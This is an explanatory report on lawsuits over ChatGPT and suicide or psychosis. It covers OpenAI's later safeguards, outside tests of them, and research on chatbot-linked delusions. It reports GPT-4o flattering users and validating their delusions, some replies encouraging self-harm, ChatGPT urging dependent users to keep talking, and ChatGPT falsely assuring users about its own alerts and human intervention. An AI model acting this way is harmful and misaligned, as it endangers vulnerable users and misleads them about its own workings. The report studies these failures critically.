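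There is little public evidence that OpenAI knew in May 2024 that GPT-4o might encourage a suicide. OpenAI mentioned emotional reliance in the system card, but that falls well short of such knowledge. The company has since said that it "learned over time" that its safeguards could weaken in long chats. Edelson PC argues that OpenAI learned this either during the shortened tests or in the following months. OpenAI would have launched GPT-4o knowing about the flaw only if it learned of it during the tests.

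The firm also alleges that, according to OpenAI's records, after May 2024 far more people began talking to ChatGPT about self-harm or while in a psychotic or other mental health crisis. If true, this could be the most important fact in the case, because OpenAI would have had months to act before Adam died. But the lawyers make the allegation "on information and belief", meaning they believe it is true but do not claim to know it first-hand. Their *News Alert* lists, among the warning signs from May 2024 to February 2025, Altman's estimate that 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide and then kill themselves. Altman gave that estimate only in September 2025, after the Raines had sued.

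OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec lists "providing self-harm instructions" as an example of harm a model could cause by obeying its user. It also notes that some chats grow too long for the model to process in full. Two months before Adam's death, OpenAI had therefore described both problems in general terms, but not how they might combine for a suicidal teenager.

The evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger is stronger for the people who died later. By early May 2025, after the sycophantic April update, OpenAI had publicly acknowledged that a model that validated doubts and urged impulsive actions could raise mental health concerns. Amaurie Lacey, Alice Carrier, Zane Shamblin and Joshua Enneking all died after that. Their families can argue that OpenAI kept GPT-4o on the market despite a danger it had described, whether or not it had rushed the launch a year earlier.

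## How has OpenAI changed ChatGPT since the suits began?

Since August 2025, OpenAI has added alerts for parents and friends, a mode for teenagers and a safer default model, and it has withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It has said very little about whether the lawsuits prompted these changes. It came closest on 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, when it said "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to share its safety plans earlier than intended. The post did not name Adam Raine, but it followed a New York Times report on his parents' suit (Edwards, 2025, *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*).

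OpenAI's announcements of parental controls, age prediction, ChatGPT for Teens and the end of GPT-4o do not mention the suits. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) covers both safety features and litigation, but it introduces the litigation with the word "Separately", and in it OpenAI promises to keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation". A defendant has reason not to present a safety change as a response to a lawsuit, so the way OpenAI describes these changes is little evidence of whether the suits prompted them.

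### Break reminders and routing

On 4 August 2025, before the first suit, OpenAI began asking users in long sessions whether it was a good time for a break, using a pop-up with a button marked "Keep chatting". It also said that ChatGPT would soon stop giving direct answers to questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend, and would help the user think the decision through.

In its 26 August post, OpenAI gave an example of a danger its safeguards could miss. If a user who has not slept for two nights says he feels invincible and can drive around the clock, ChatGPT might treat this as play and reinforce it by asking curious questions. OpenAI promised an update that would make ChatGPT explain the danger and recommend rest. It was also considering a network of licensed therapists whom users could reach through ChatGPT, but the safeguards it listed in May 2026 do not include such a network.

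A week later, OpenAI announced that it would route some sensitive conversations to a different model. ChatGPT already had a router, a program that chooses between a fast model and a slower "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), signs of acute distress would now trigger a switch to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected", so someone who had chosen GPT-4o could get a reply from GPT-5. In the company's tests, reasoning models had followed safety rules more consistently and been harder to trick.

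Some paying subscribers resented the switch. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting parental controls starting today* quotes a Reddit user who told ChatGPT that a storm had knocked over his plant. The chatbot replied, "Just breathe. It's going to be okay. You're safe now."

### Parental controls

OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September 2025. A parent and a teenager of at least 13 can link their accounts if both agree. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), linking automatically reduces graphic content, viral challenges, material about extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. Only the parent can turn this filter off. Parents can also set quiet hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, and switch off its memory or voice mode. If the teenager unlinks the account, the parent gets a message.

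The alerts are the most relevant to the suits. When OpenAI's software detects that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case. If they see signs of acute distress, they contact the parents by email, text message and phone notification. OpenAI was also working out when to call the emergency services if it could not reach a parent. Only a month earlier, it had said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy. It had since said in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it would put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflict.

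A system like this might have alerted Adam Raine's parents, given how many of his messages their lawyers say OpenAI's software flagged. But they would have had to link their accounts first, and they did not know how he was using ChatGPT until after he died. Controls that parents have to set up are least likely to help when parents see no reason for concern. Torney and Radesky write in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls don't help most families because people do not understand or adopt them. In February 2026, OpenAI described families' engagement with the controls as "encouraging" but gave no number.

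### The October 2025 update

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model. It published the results on 27 October in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. More than 170 clinicians helped with the update, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the model's replies.

| Type of conversation | Fall in poor replies in real use | Fall compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Score on hard tests, before and after |
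|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

OpenAI counts a reply as "poor" if it does not fully comply with the company's own guidelines, so a 65% fall in poor replies does not mean 65% fewer dangerous ones. The figures for real use and the test scores compare the update with the 15 August version of GPT-5. Only the clinicians' ratings compare it with GPT-4o, and they show the smallest gains. The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

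The improvement looks larger on tests than in real use. On the tests for psychosis and mania, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of about 89%, compared with a 65% drop in real use. OpenAI warns that its real-use estimates are uncertain because these conversations are so rare that small changes in how it detects them can shift the results.

OpenAI also reported that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. This addresses the weakness it admitted in August, but OpenAI chose both the conversations and the standard for reliability.

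The same post includes a sample reply to a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. ChatGPT tells him plainly that nothing can do this, suggests grounding exercises and recommends talking to a professional or a trusted friend. It then writes "Let's keep talking" and asks what frightens him most. This reply handles the delusion far better than the ones Jacob Irwin received. But OpenAI presents the invitation to keep talking as part of a good answer, and the families complain about this kind of invitation.

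### Age prediction

Parental controls work only if a parent links an account to the teenager's. In January 2026, OpenAI began using software to estimate which users are under 18. The estimate is based on the account's age, when the person is active, how their use changes over time and the age they have given, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). If the software estimates that a user may be a minor, ChatGPT restricts much the same content as on linked accounts, along with depictions of self-harm. Adults misidentified as minors can have the restrictions removed by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company.

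Age prediction also has a commercial purpose. Reuters' *OpenAI introduces global age prediction feature on ChatGPT to identify minor accounts* (2026) notes that OpenAI was preparing to allow adult content. If OpenAI can identify minors, it can relax its rules for adults, and six of the first eight suits concern adults.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but quickly brought it back for paying subscribers. Some users had grown attached to the model and protested strongly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI later said these users had wanted more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

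OpenAI's decision to keep offering GPT-4o may be awkward for the company in court. By 7 August it had acknowledged that the model sometimes missed signs of delusion, and had published tests showing that it was far more sycophantic than GPT-5. OpenAI still offered GPT-4o for another six months. From the autumn, ChatGPT was supposed to route users in distress to another model, but this reduced the risk only if the software recognized their distress.

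On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in two weeks. It said that newer models now had the improvements GPT-4o's users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share may understate demand, because free users could not choose GPT-4o. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by then, so 0.1% could mean several hundred thousand people.

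OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. ARY News' *OpenAI officially retires GPT-4o and legacy models* (2026) reports that users grieved for it on Reddit. OpenAI had written that it knew the loss would "feel frustrating for some users".

There is little evidence that OpenAI retired GPT-4o in response to the seven suits filed in November. OpenAI retired several other models on the same day. It also kept GPT-4o available to outside developers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. That fits the company's stated reason, low demand in ChatGPT, better than a judgment that the model was too dangerous to offer.

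OpenAI also tried to keep what people had liked about GPT-4o. It said their feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users pick a "Friendly" style and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. The families blame GPT-4o's humanlike warmth for much of the harm, so some of what they object to remains even though OpenAI has removed the model.

### Trusted Contact

In May 2026, OpenAI gave adults an optional version of the parental alert. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

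1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If OpenAI's software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. It also suggests ways for the user to start that conversation.
3. Trained staff review the situation, and OpenAI aims for them to do so in under an hour.
4. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message that gives the general reason and a link to advice, but no part of the chat.

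ChatGPT told Zane Shamblin that a human would step in, but none did, and Joshua Enneking's family believes he waited for one. With Trusted Contact, a person reviews the case but does not join the chat. Shamblin's last conversation lasted more than four hours, so an alert sent within an hour might have reached his contact in time, if he had named one beforehand and that person had been awake. People who hide suicidal thoughts from everyone may never name a contact, and users can remove theirs at any time.

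### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions and study tools within ordinary ChatGPT. It switches on when a user gives an age between 13 and 17 or when OpenAI's software estimates that the user is under 18. It applies to free and paid personal accounts, and users placed in it by mistake can leave by verifying their age, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026).

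The rules on relationships are the most relevant to the suits. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) bars romantic talk with teenagers, as well as replies that make them dependent on the chatbot or suggest that it has feelings. OpenAI also extended parental alerts to cover eating disorders.

### Do the safeguards work?

In August 2025, PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reported on a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group had researchers pose as vulnerable teenagers and rated more than half of ChatGPT's 1,200 replies as dangerous. That October, after OpenAI had added parental controls, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found better safety features but "critical gaps".

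The same group's research arm ran the most thorough recent test. For Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers sent more than 4,000 prompts from July to September 2026, about half before the teen mode launched and half after. They rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses that the institute takes money from industry, including companies whose products it evaluates.

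ChatGPT did well on some of what the families complain about. It generally gave no instructions for suicide or self-harm, and it refused explicit sexual role-play. Clinicians judged much of its advice sound. It was less reliable at pointing teenagers to help. Psychiatrists had picked out 201 prompts in advance that called for a crisis resource, and the testers ran them on accounts registered to 13-year-olds:

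| What the reply included | Before the teen mode | After |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts and could easily be chance. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen mode may not have caused the larger falls. On prompts about suicide and self-harm, 12% of replies offered no resources both before and after the launch.

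Parental alerts did worse. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and openly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but received no alerts. Over weeks of broader testing, they received four alerts, one of them three hours late and another three days late.

OpenAI disputes this result. Its spokesperson told NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that linking takes several hours to take effect and that the testers had not waited long enough. The institute answers that some of its accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts. It believes that alerts depend on weeks of worrying conversations rather than the seriousness of any single one. But the accounts with weeks of history had also certainly finished linking, so OpenAI's explanation could account for much of the pattern. One of the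 four alerts is also dated 28 August, three days after the second round began. The institute could help settle this by publishing separate results for the accounts that had been linked for more than three hours.

Even if OpenAI is right, parents who link an account out of sudden worry have no protection for the first few hours. OpenAI added the delay to its help page only after seeing the institute's draft.

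Age prediction also failed in a short test. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, talked about middle school and said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but the accounts never moved to the teen mode. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) includes OpenAI's response that its software deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks to predict a user's age, with some extra protections in the meantime. That is a long time in these cases, given that Allan Brooks's whole delusion lasted about three weeks.

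ChatGPT's break reminders seem to depend on the number of messages in a single chat, not the time spent on ChatGPT. Testers saw two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in chats of more than 150 messages, and none in three-hour sessions split across several chats. Amaurie Lacey opened four chats on his last day, so a reminder might never have appeared.

Several of the smaller findings resemble allegations in the complaints. When a tester wrote that friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me," the same reply it gave before the teen mode. It told one teenager that it would not contact her parents, although alerts were switched on, which was another false assurance about its own workings like those it gave Brooks. Late in a conversation about hearing voices, ChatGPT showed two replies and asked which the user preferred. It is surprising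 that it would still ask this of someone in an apparent psychotic crisis, because OpenAI had blamed its sycophantic update of April 2025 partly on how it used feedback from users.

OpenAI says its own larger dataset shows an increase in hotline information for users under 18 during the same period. It also released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT around that time, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). In September, it had published a set of mental health tests, built with more than 80 licensed experts, that other researchers can use (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, OpenAI, 2026).

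### What critics still want

Fowler (2026), writing for the institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, wants OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it can show that its protections work. On the day of the launch, Torney and Radesky asked for basic figures that OpenAI had not published: how many families have linked accounts, how long alerts take, and how often the system misses a teenager in danger. Those figures would be better evidence of how well the safeguards work than any outside test, because only OpenAI can see what happens to real users.

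None of these changes makes ChatGPT end a conversation about suicide, as the Raines' lawyers argue it should have done with Adam. The eight states that sued in October 2026 want courts to order stricter protections for minors, according to The News International's *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety* (2026). They also allege that ChatGPT helped users plan violence. About two weeks after they sued, OpenAI announced tighter limits on what ChatGPT tells teenagers about weapons and new safeguards against violence for all users (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026)).

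## Can a chatbot cause psychosis or suicide?

No study has shown that a chatbot can cause psychosis or suicide in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. There is reasonable evidence that chatbots can worsen existing delusions. There is much less evidence on suicide, although most of the first eight lawsuits involve deaths.

Saying that a chatbot "caused" psychosis or suicide can mean that it made a healthy person ill, brought on an illness that was already likely, made an existing one worse, or kept someone from getting help. Each claim depends on what would have happened to the same person with different replies, or with no chatbot at all. Nobody can observe that, so researchers compare groups of people or look for patterns over time.

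### How many users show signs of a crisis?

The most widely quoted figures come from OpenAI, which used software to look for signs of distress in ChatGPT conversations and published its estimates in October 2025. The last column applies those estimates to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
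| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some users show more than one sign, so the rows cannot be added together.

These figures would not be zero even if ChatGPT were harmless, because any service with 800 million users has many who are psychotic or suicidal for other reasons. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether "AI psychosis" should count as a separate condition, adds that the 0.07% figure does not distinguish psychosis from delusions linked to AI. OpenAI's records could allow more useful comparisons, such as how common signs of mania were in the weeks before and after the sycophantic update of April 2025.

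The estimates are also uncertain. As with the self-harm flags, false alarms can outnumber real cases when a sign is this rare, as OpenAI acknowledges. The software presumably misses some people too, since a delusion can be hard to spot in writing.

### What doctors have seen

Some of the clinical evidence comes from case reports, in which doctors describe a single patient. These reports can show that a chatbot endorsed a patient's delusions, but they rarely show what started the illness.

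Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. As the title indicates, they attribute the episode itself to a substance he had taken. In Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, a 19-year-old's psychosis clearly came before his reported chatbot use. He already believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission when he was referred for treatment. He was reported to be spending most evenings alone with a chatbot only later, after six weeks of medication had done little.

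*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports a case from London in which events came in a different order. A 13-year-old girl exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months before she arrived in hospital with hallucinations and delusions of grandeur. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and had suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a slight fever and fluctuating confusion, which can be signs of a physical illness, and doctors tested her extensively.

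*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. It found 73 patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI. Chatbot use seemed to have made the psychosis worse in 28 of them. Another 17 had used AI harmlessly, for example to look up recipes, and the remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

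The team then sorted the 28 harmful cases by the part the chatbot had played:

- In 18, it amplified symptoms that the patient already had.
- In six, it became the subject of the delusion.
- In three, it seemed to set off new symptoms in someone who had been healthy.
- One case fitted none of the categories.

Only three of more than 200,000 patients therefore match what the lawyers say happened to people like Allan Brooks. That may be an undercount, because it depends on a clinician asking about chatbots and recording the answer. Brooks himself would not appear in such a study, because he has no hospital record.

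Of the 28 patients, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 harmless users. This could mean that chatbots are especially risky when a psychotic illness is just starting. But a first psychotic episode does not mean that someone was well before. Of the 28 patients, 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before and 25 had a history of psychiatric medication. Since 16 and 17 add up to 33, at least five of the first-episode patients must have been in hospital earlier for something else. The difference between the groups could also be partly due to clinicians asking more questions about recent habits when a patient's psychosis is new.

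The timing of the cases is weak evidence against GPT-4o in particular. Bergson and colleagues note that 24 of the 28 cases date from after its release, but that period makes up more than half of the study, and ChatGPT's user base grew enormously during it. They also say that their rate of 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07%, but theirs is the share of mental health patients with a documented case over more than three years, while OpenAI's is the share of all users who show possible signs in one week.

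According to Aarhus University's *New research*, a Danish team screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38, or about 0.07%, whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them. This rate is higher than Vanderbilt's, partly because the team counted suicidal thoughts and eating disorders as well as delusions. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, calls these cases "the tip of the iceberg" but says a causal link is difficult to prove. He was testing his own hypothesis, proposed in 2023, that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis.

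### People who say chatbots harmed them

The Human Line Project, a support group based in Montreal, collects accounts from people who believe a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 of these accounts, about half of them from relatives, partners or friends. Clinicians judged that 102 described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. About two thirds of the 185 accounts involved ChatGPT, and four described a suicide.

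Only 32% mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but the true share was probably higher because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about one. Among people reporting their own experience, the figure was 55%.

In most of the accounts that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. That fits the theory that GPT-4o became more dangerous that spring, when OpenAI released the sycophantic update and let ChatGPT draw on earlier chats. But the group began collecting these accounts in August 2025, and people are more likely to report something that has just happened. Morrin and colleagues mention growing use of chatbots as another explanation. They describe their results as an early signal that cannot show how common such harm is or what causes it.

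Chat logs are better evidence than users' memories. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 users, many of whom came from the same support group. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o. They had an AI model label every message and checked a sample by hand. About 15% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbot implied that it was sentient in 21% of its messages. The chatbot was sycophantic in more than 70% of its messages according to one passage in the paper and more than 80% according to another.

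The researchers checked by hand every message the software had marked as suicidal and confirmed 69. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of its replies to these messages, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The sample is small, but the pattern is consistent with the complaints, which describe ChatGPT giving a hotline number at one moment and something harmful at another.

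Nobody can use these logs to estimate the risk to an ordinary user. The participants came forward because they had been harmed, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions.

### A feedback loop, or an illness that was already starting?

The main theory is that user and chatbot reinforce each other. A user suggests that he may have discovered something important. The chatbot agrees and elaborates, and the user becomes more confident and makes a bolder claim, which the chatbot also agrees with. Psychiatrists have long described a similar pattern between two people, called *folie à deux*, in which one person has a false belief and a close companion comes to share and strengthen it.

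*The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, describes a version called the "amplification spiral", in which the chatbot also copies the user's way of speaking and tailors its replies to them. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) adds the chatbot's tendency to invent facts, which matters because agreement alone might not convince a skeptical user such as Brooks.

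Another explanation is that people use chatbots more when they are becoming ill. Someone who is sleeping badly, avoiding friends and fixated on an idea may well spend the night discussing it with ChatGPT. The chats would then get longer and stranger as the illness developed, even if they didn't cause it. Carlbring and Andersson point out in *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (2025) that patients in earlier decades believed radio or television was sending them messages. The technology gave these delusions their content without necessarily causing them. Unlike a radio, however, a chatbot replies to its user. Carlbring and Andersson also consider sycophancy hazardous, because therapists are supposed to avoid colluding with a delusion.

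A survey gives the rival account some support. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 and screened them for early signs of psychosis with a standard questionnaire. People who had tried AI chatbots scored about the same as people who never had. Among users, however, 22% of those at elevated risk used chatbots several times a day, compared with 10% of the rest. Users at elevated risk also had about three times the odds of seeing a chatbot as a therapist.

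The survey questioned everyone only once, so it can't show whether vulnerable people are drawn to heavy use or heavy use makes people more vulnerable. The questionnaire placed 28% of users in the elevated group, and most of them will never develop psychosis.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tests the two accounts most directly. It also uses logs from 19 users, apparently the same people. The researchers labeled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, then tried to predict the next label from the earlier ones. They compared a statistical model in which user and chatbot could influence each other with one in which influence ran only from user to chatbot. The two-way model fitted far better. The statistic for comparing them was 2,988, and anything above about 16 would have been strong evidence of a difference.

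In the two-way model, each delusional message makes later messages more likely to be delusional, and this effect then fades. The researchers measured the effect in log-odds, where adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Influence | Initial push | Turns until it halves | Average push over the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
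| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A typical user in the study had about a 5% chance of endorsing a delusion in a given message when earlier messages had no influence. A delusional reply from the chatbot raised this to about 15% when its effect was strongest. Users influenced the chatbot much more strongly, but their influence faded faster.

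On average, the strongest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep endorsing it, which is consistent with how these models process the conversation again before each reply. This also suggests that sycophancy is only part of the problem, because a model that stopped flattering its users could still keep repeating its own earlier mistakes.

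Mehta and colleagues caution that prediction over time does not prove cause. Labeling errors are another reason to doubt the result, because the software missed about a fifth of the users' delusional messages. Suppose the chatbot only echoed its users and never changed their minds. When the software missed a user's delusional message, it could still catch the chatbot's echo, which would then help predict what the user wrote next. The chatbot would seem to influence the user, even though its messages were only a second measurement of the user's beliefs. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores labeling errors, but they do not test how much of the effect these errors could explain.

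The two accounts are compatible, since an early illness could lead someone to use a chatbot heavily, and the chatbot could then make the illness worse. In the Depression Center's *AI and psychosis*, the chair of psychiatry at the University of Michigan's medical center explains that psychosis often starts when a trigger, such as a strong drug or a breakup, affects someone with an underlying vulnerability. Weeks of sleepless conversation with a chatbot could plausibly be such a trigger, and the Vanderbilt records fit this explanation better than the idea that chatbots regularly make healthy people psychotic.

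### Experiments and simulated patients

No ethics board would let researchers settle the question by randomly assigning people to a sycophantic or a cautious chatbot and seeing who becomes deluded, so trials measure milder outcomes. Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that sycophantic AI makes people less inclined to act considerately towards others and more dependent on the chatbot. This shows that sycophancy can change how people behave, but the effect is much milder than psychosis.

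MIT and OpenAI ran the best-known trial of ChatGPT and wellbeing in 2025. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but let them choose how much to use ChatGPT. Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent on it, but this is a correlation, with the same ambiguity as the survey of young Americans. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 papers, also finds that problematic chatbot use is correlated with mental health symptoms.

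Other researchers test chatbots with scripted cases instead of real patients. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), two psychiatrists chose 28 combinations of illness and risk, and GPT-5.4 wrote a version of each at four levels of urgency, from routine to emergency. Tests like this are cheap and safe, and researchers can give every chatbot the same case. The scoping review found that chatbots in such studies often fall short of clinical standards.

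However, *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that one-message tests miss danger that builds up over days or weeks. To catch this danger, some researchers simulate whole conversations. Bergson and colleagues cite one such study in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long exchanges, while the newer GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusional ideas. This supports the claim that GPT-4o was worse than it had to be. But a simulated patient cannot become ill, so the study can only measure what the chatbot writes.

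### Do chatbots help some distressed users?

Chatbots probably do help some people. Moore and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. Their symptoms fell significantly more than those of people on a waiting list. In another study they cite, clinical psychologists rated AI replies to people seeking support on Reddit as no less empathetic than replies from other users.

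The trial is good evidence that a chatbot can help, but weaker evidence about GPT-4o, because a chatbot made for treatment differs from a general one that also writes code and plays characters. The comparison group was on a waiting list and got no attention, so the trial cannot show whether the chatbot did better than an hour a week with a sympathetic listener. Østergaard says he is "not impressed" by the trials so far, although his own study found that some patients used chatbots to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely.

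In a national survey that Moore and colleagues cite, 24% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for mental health. If ChatGPT comforts or redirects even a small share of them, it may prevent some deaths, and those cases would never appear in a lawsuit. It could also protect some users and harm others.

### How many deaths would there be anyway?

Even if ChatGPT had no effect on suicide, some of its users would kill themselves, and it is possible to estimate how many.

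1. The plaintiffs' lawyers put the number of American users at 67.7 million. Assume that all of them use ChatGPT every week.
2. The US suicide rate in 2024 was 13.7 per 100,000 people, according to KFF's *Suicide Deaths*.
3. 67.7 million people make up 677 groups of 100,000, and 677 × 13.7 is about 9,300.

About 9,300 American users would therefore die by suicide in a year, or nearly 180 a week, even if ChatGPT were completely harmless. This is a rough figure, because the users may be younger or more troubled than the population as a whole. (Altman's worldwide estimate of 1,500 a week looks like a similar calculation rather than a count of real cases.)

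Many of these people would also leave distressing chats behind. If only one in 20 had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, some 460 families a year could find such a conversation. That is far more than the 33 suits in the coordinated group, so the number of suits is not evidence that ChatGPT raises the risk of suicide.

A small number of suits does not show that ChatGPT is safe either. If it raised its users' risk of suicide by 1%, about 93 more Americans would die each year. Nobody could detect that increase, because the yearly total of around 9,300 suicides would vary by about as much through chance alone. A 1% decrease, which would save about 93 people a year, would be just as hard to detect.

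National figures are little help for the same reason. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports 48,824 suicides in 2024 and a provisional 48,789 in 2025, when ChatGPT use was growing quickly. That makes a huge effect unlikely, but there could still have been hundreds of extra deaths, offset by other changes such as wider use of the 988 crisis line.

The same reasoning applies to psychosis. The Depression Center cites survey data showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice, and psychosis most often begins at about that age. If people who develop psychosis use AI for such advice at the same rate as others their age, more than a fifth of new patients in this group would have done so even if AI did not cause their illness.

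### What a transcript can add

If a pharmacist gives a customer the wrong pills and the customer dies, the death rate among all the pharmacy's customers is very weak evidence of whether the pills killed that customer. The details of the case matter much more. A chat log can show some of those details, such as who first raised an idea, what information the chatbot had at the time, and whether the person was still undecided.

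This is why ChatGPT's reply to Adam Raine about leaving a sign of his plans matters so much. The exchange supports the claim that a different reply might have saved him, which is much narrower than the claim that chatbots cause suicide. Statistics about other users don't make it more or less damaging.

Even a complete chat log cannot show what would have happened if ChatGPT had replied better. Mehta and colleagues note that simply contradicting a delusion often fails, as Jacob Irwin's family found when they argued with him. A log also omits whatever the person did not type, such as a quarrel at home or a missed dose of medication, and it may be incomplete, as Amaurie Lacey's is.

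Researchers could learn more by combining medical records with chat logs. The teams at Vanderbilt and in Denmark had medical records but no chats, while Moore and colleagues had chats but almost no medical information. Bergson and colleagues want studies that follow patients over time and include their chat logs. Such studies could show whether symptoms tend to appear before or after the chatbot starts to encourage them.

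## Who are the lawyers bringing these suits?

Four legal groups brought the first eight suits: the Social Media Victims Law Center, the Tech Justice Law Project, Edelson PC and the Lanier Law Firm. Between them they had already sued asbestos makers, drug companies, social media platforms and another chatbot company.

### From asbestos to chatbots

Matthew Bergman represented people with mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, for 30 years before he founded his current firm in 2021, according to Social Media Victims Law Center's *Matthew Bergman Recognized in The Trial Lawyer Magazine* (2026). He had never handled an internet case before then. Pirate Wires traces his move into internet cases to Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who leaked internal company documents that September.

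Bergman treats an app as a defective product. Section 230 shields online services from liability for content that other people supply, which makes it hard to sue over a harmful video, so he sues over the design of the feed that recommended it. For example, TIME's *The Lawyer Suing Social-Media Companies On Behalf of Kids* (2025) describes his work for Norma Nazario, whose 15-year-old son died while riding on the outside of a subway train. Her suit blames the "unreasonably dangerous design" of TikTok and Instagram for encouraging the stunt. According to Bergman's biography at Lewis & Clark Law School, his firm has more than 2,500 clients, so the ChatGPT plaintiffs are a small part of its business.

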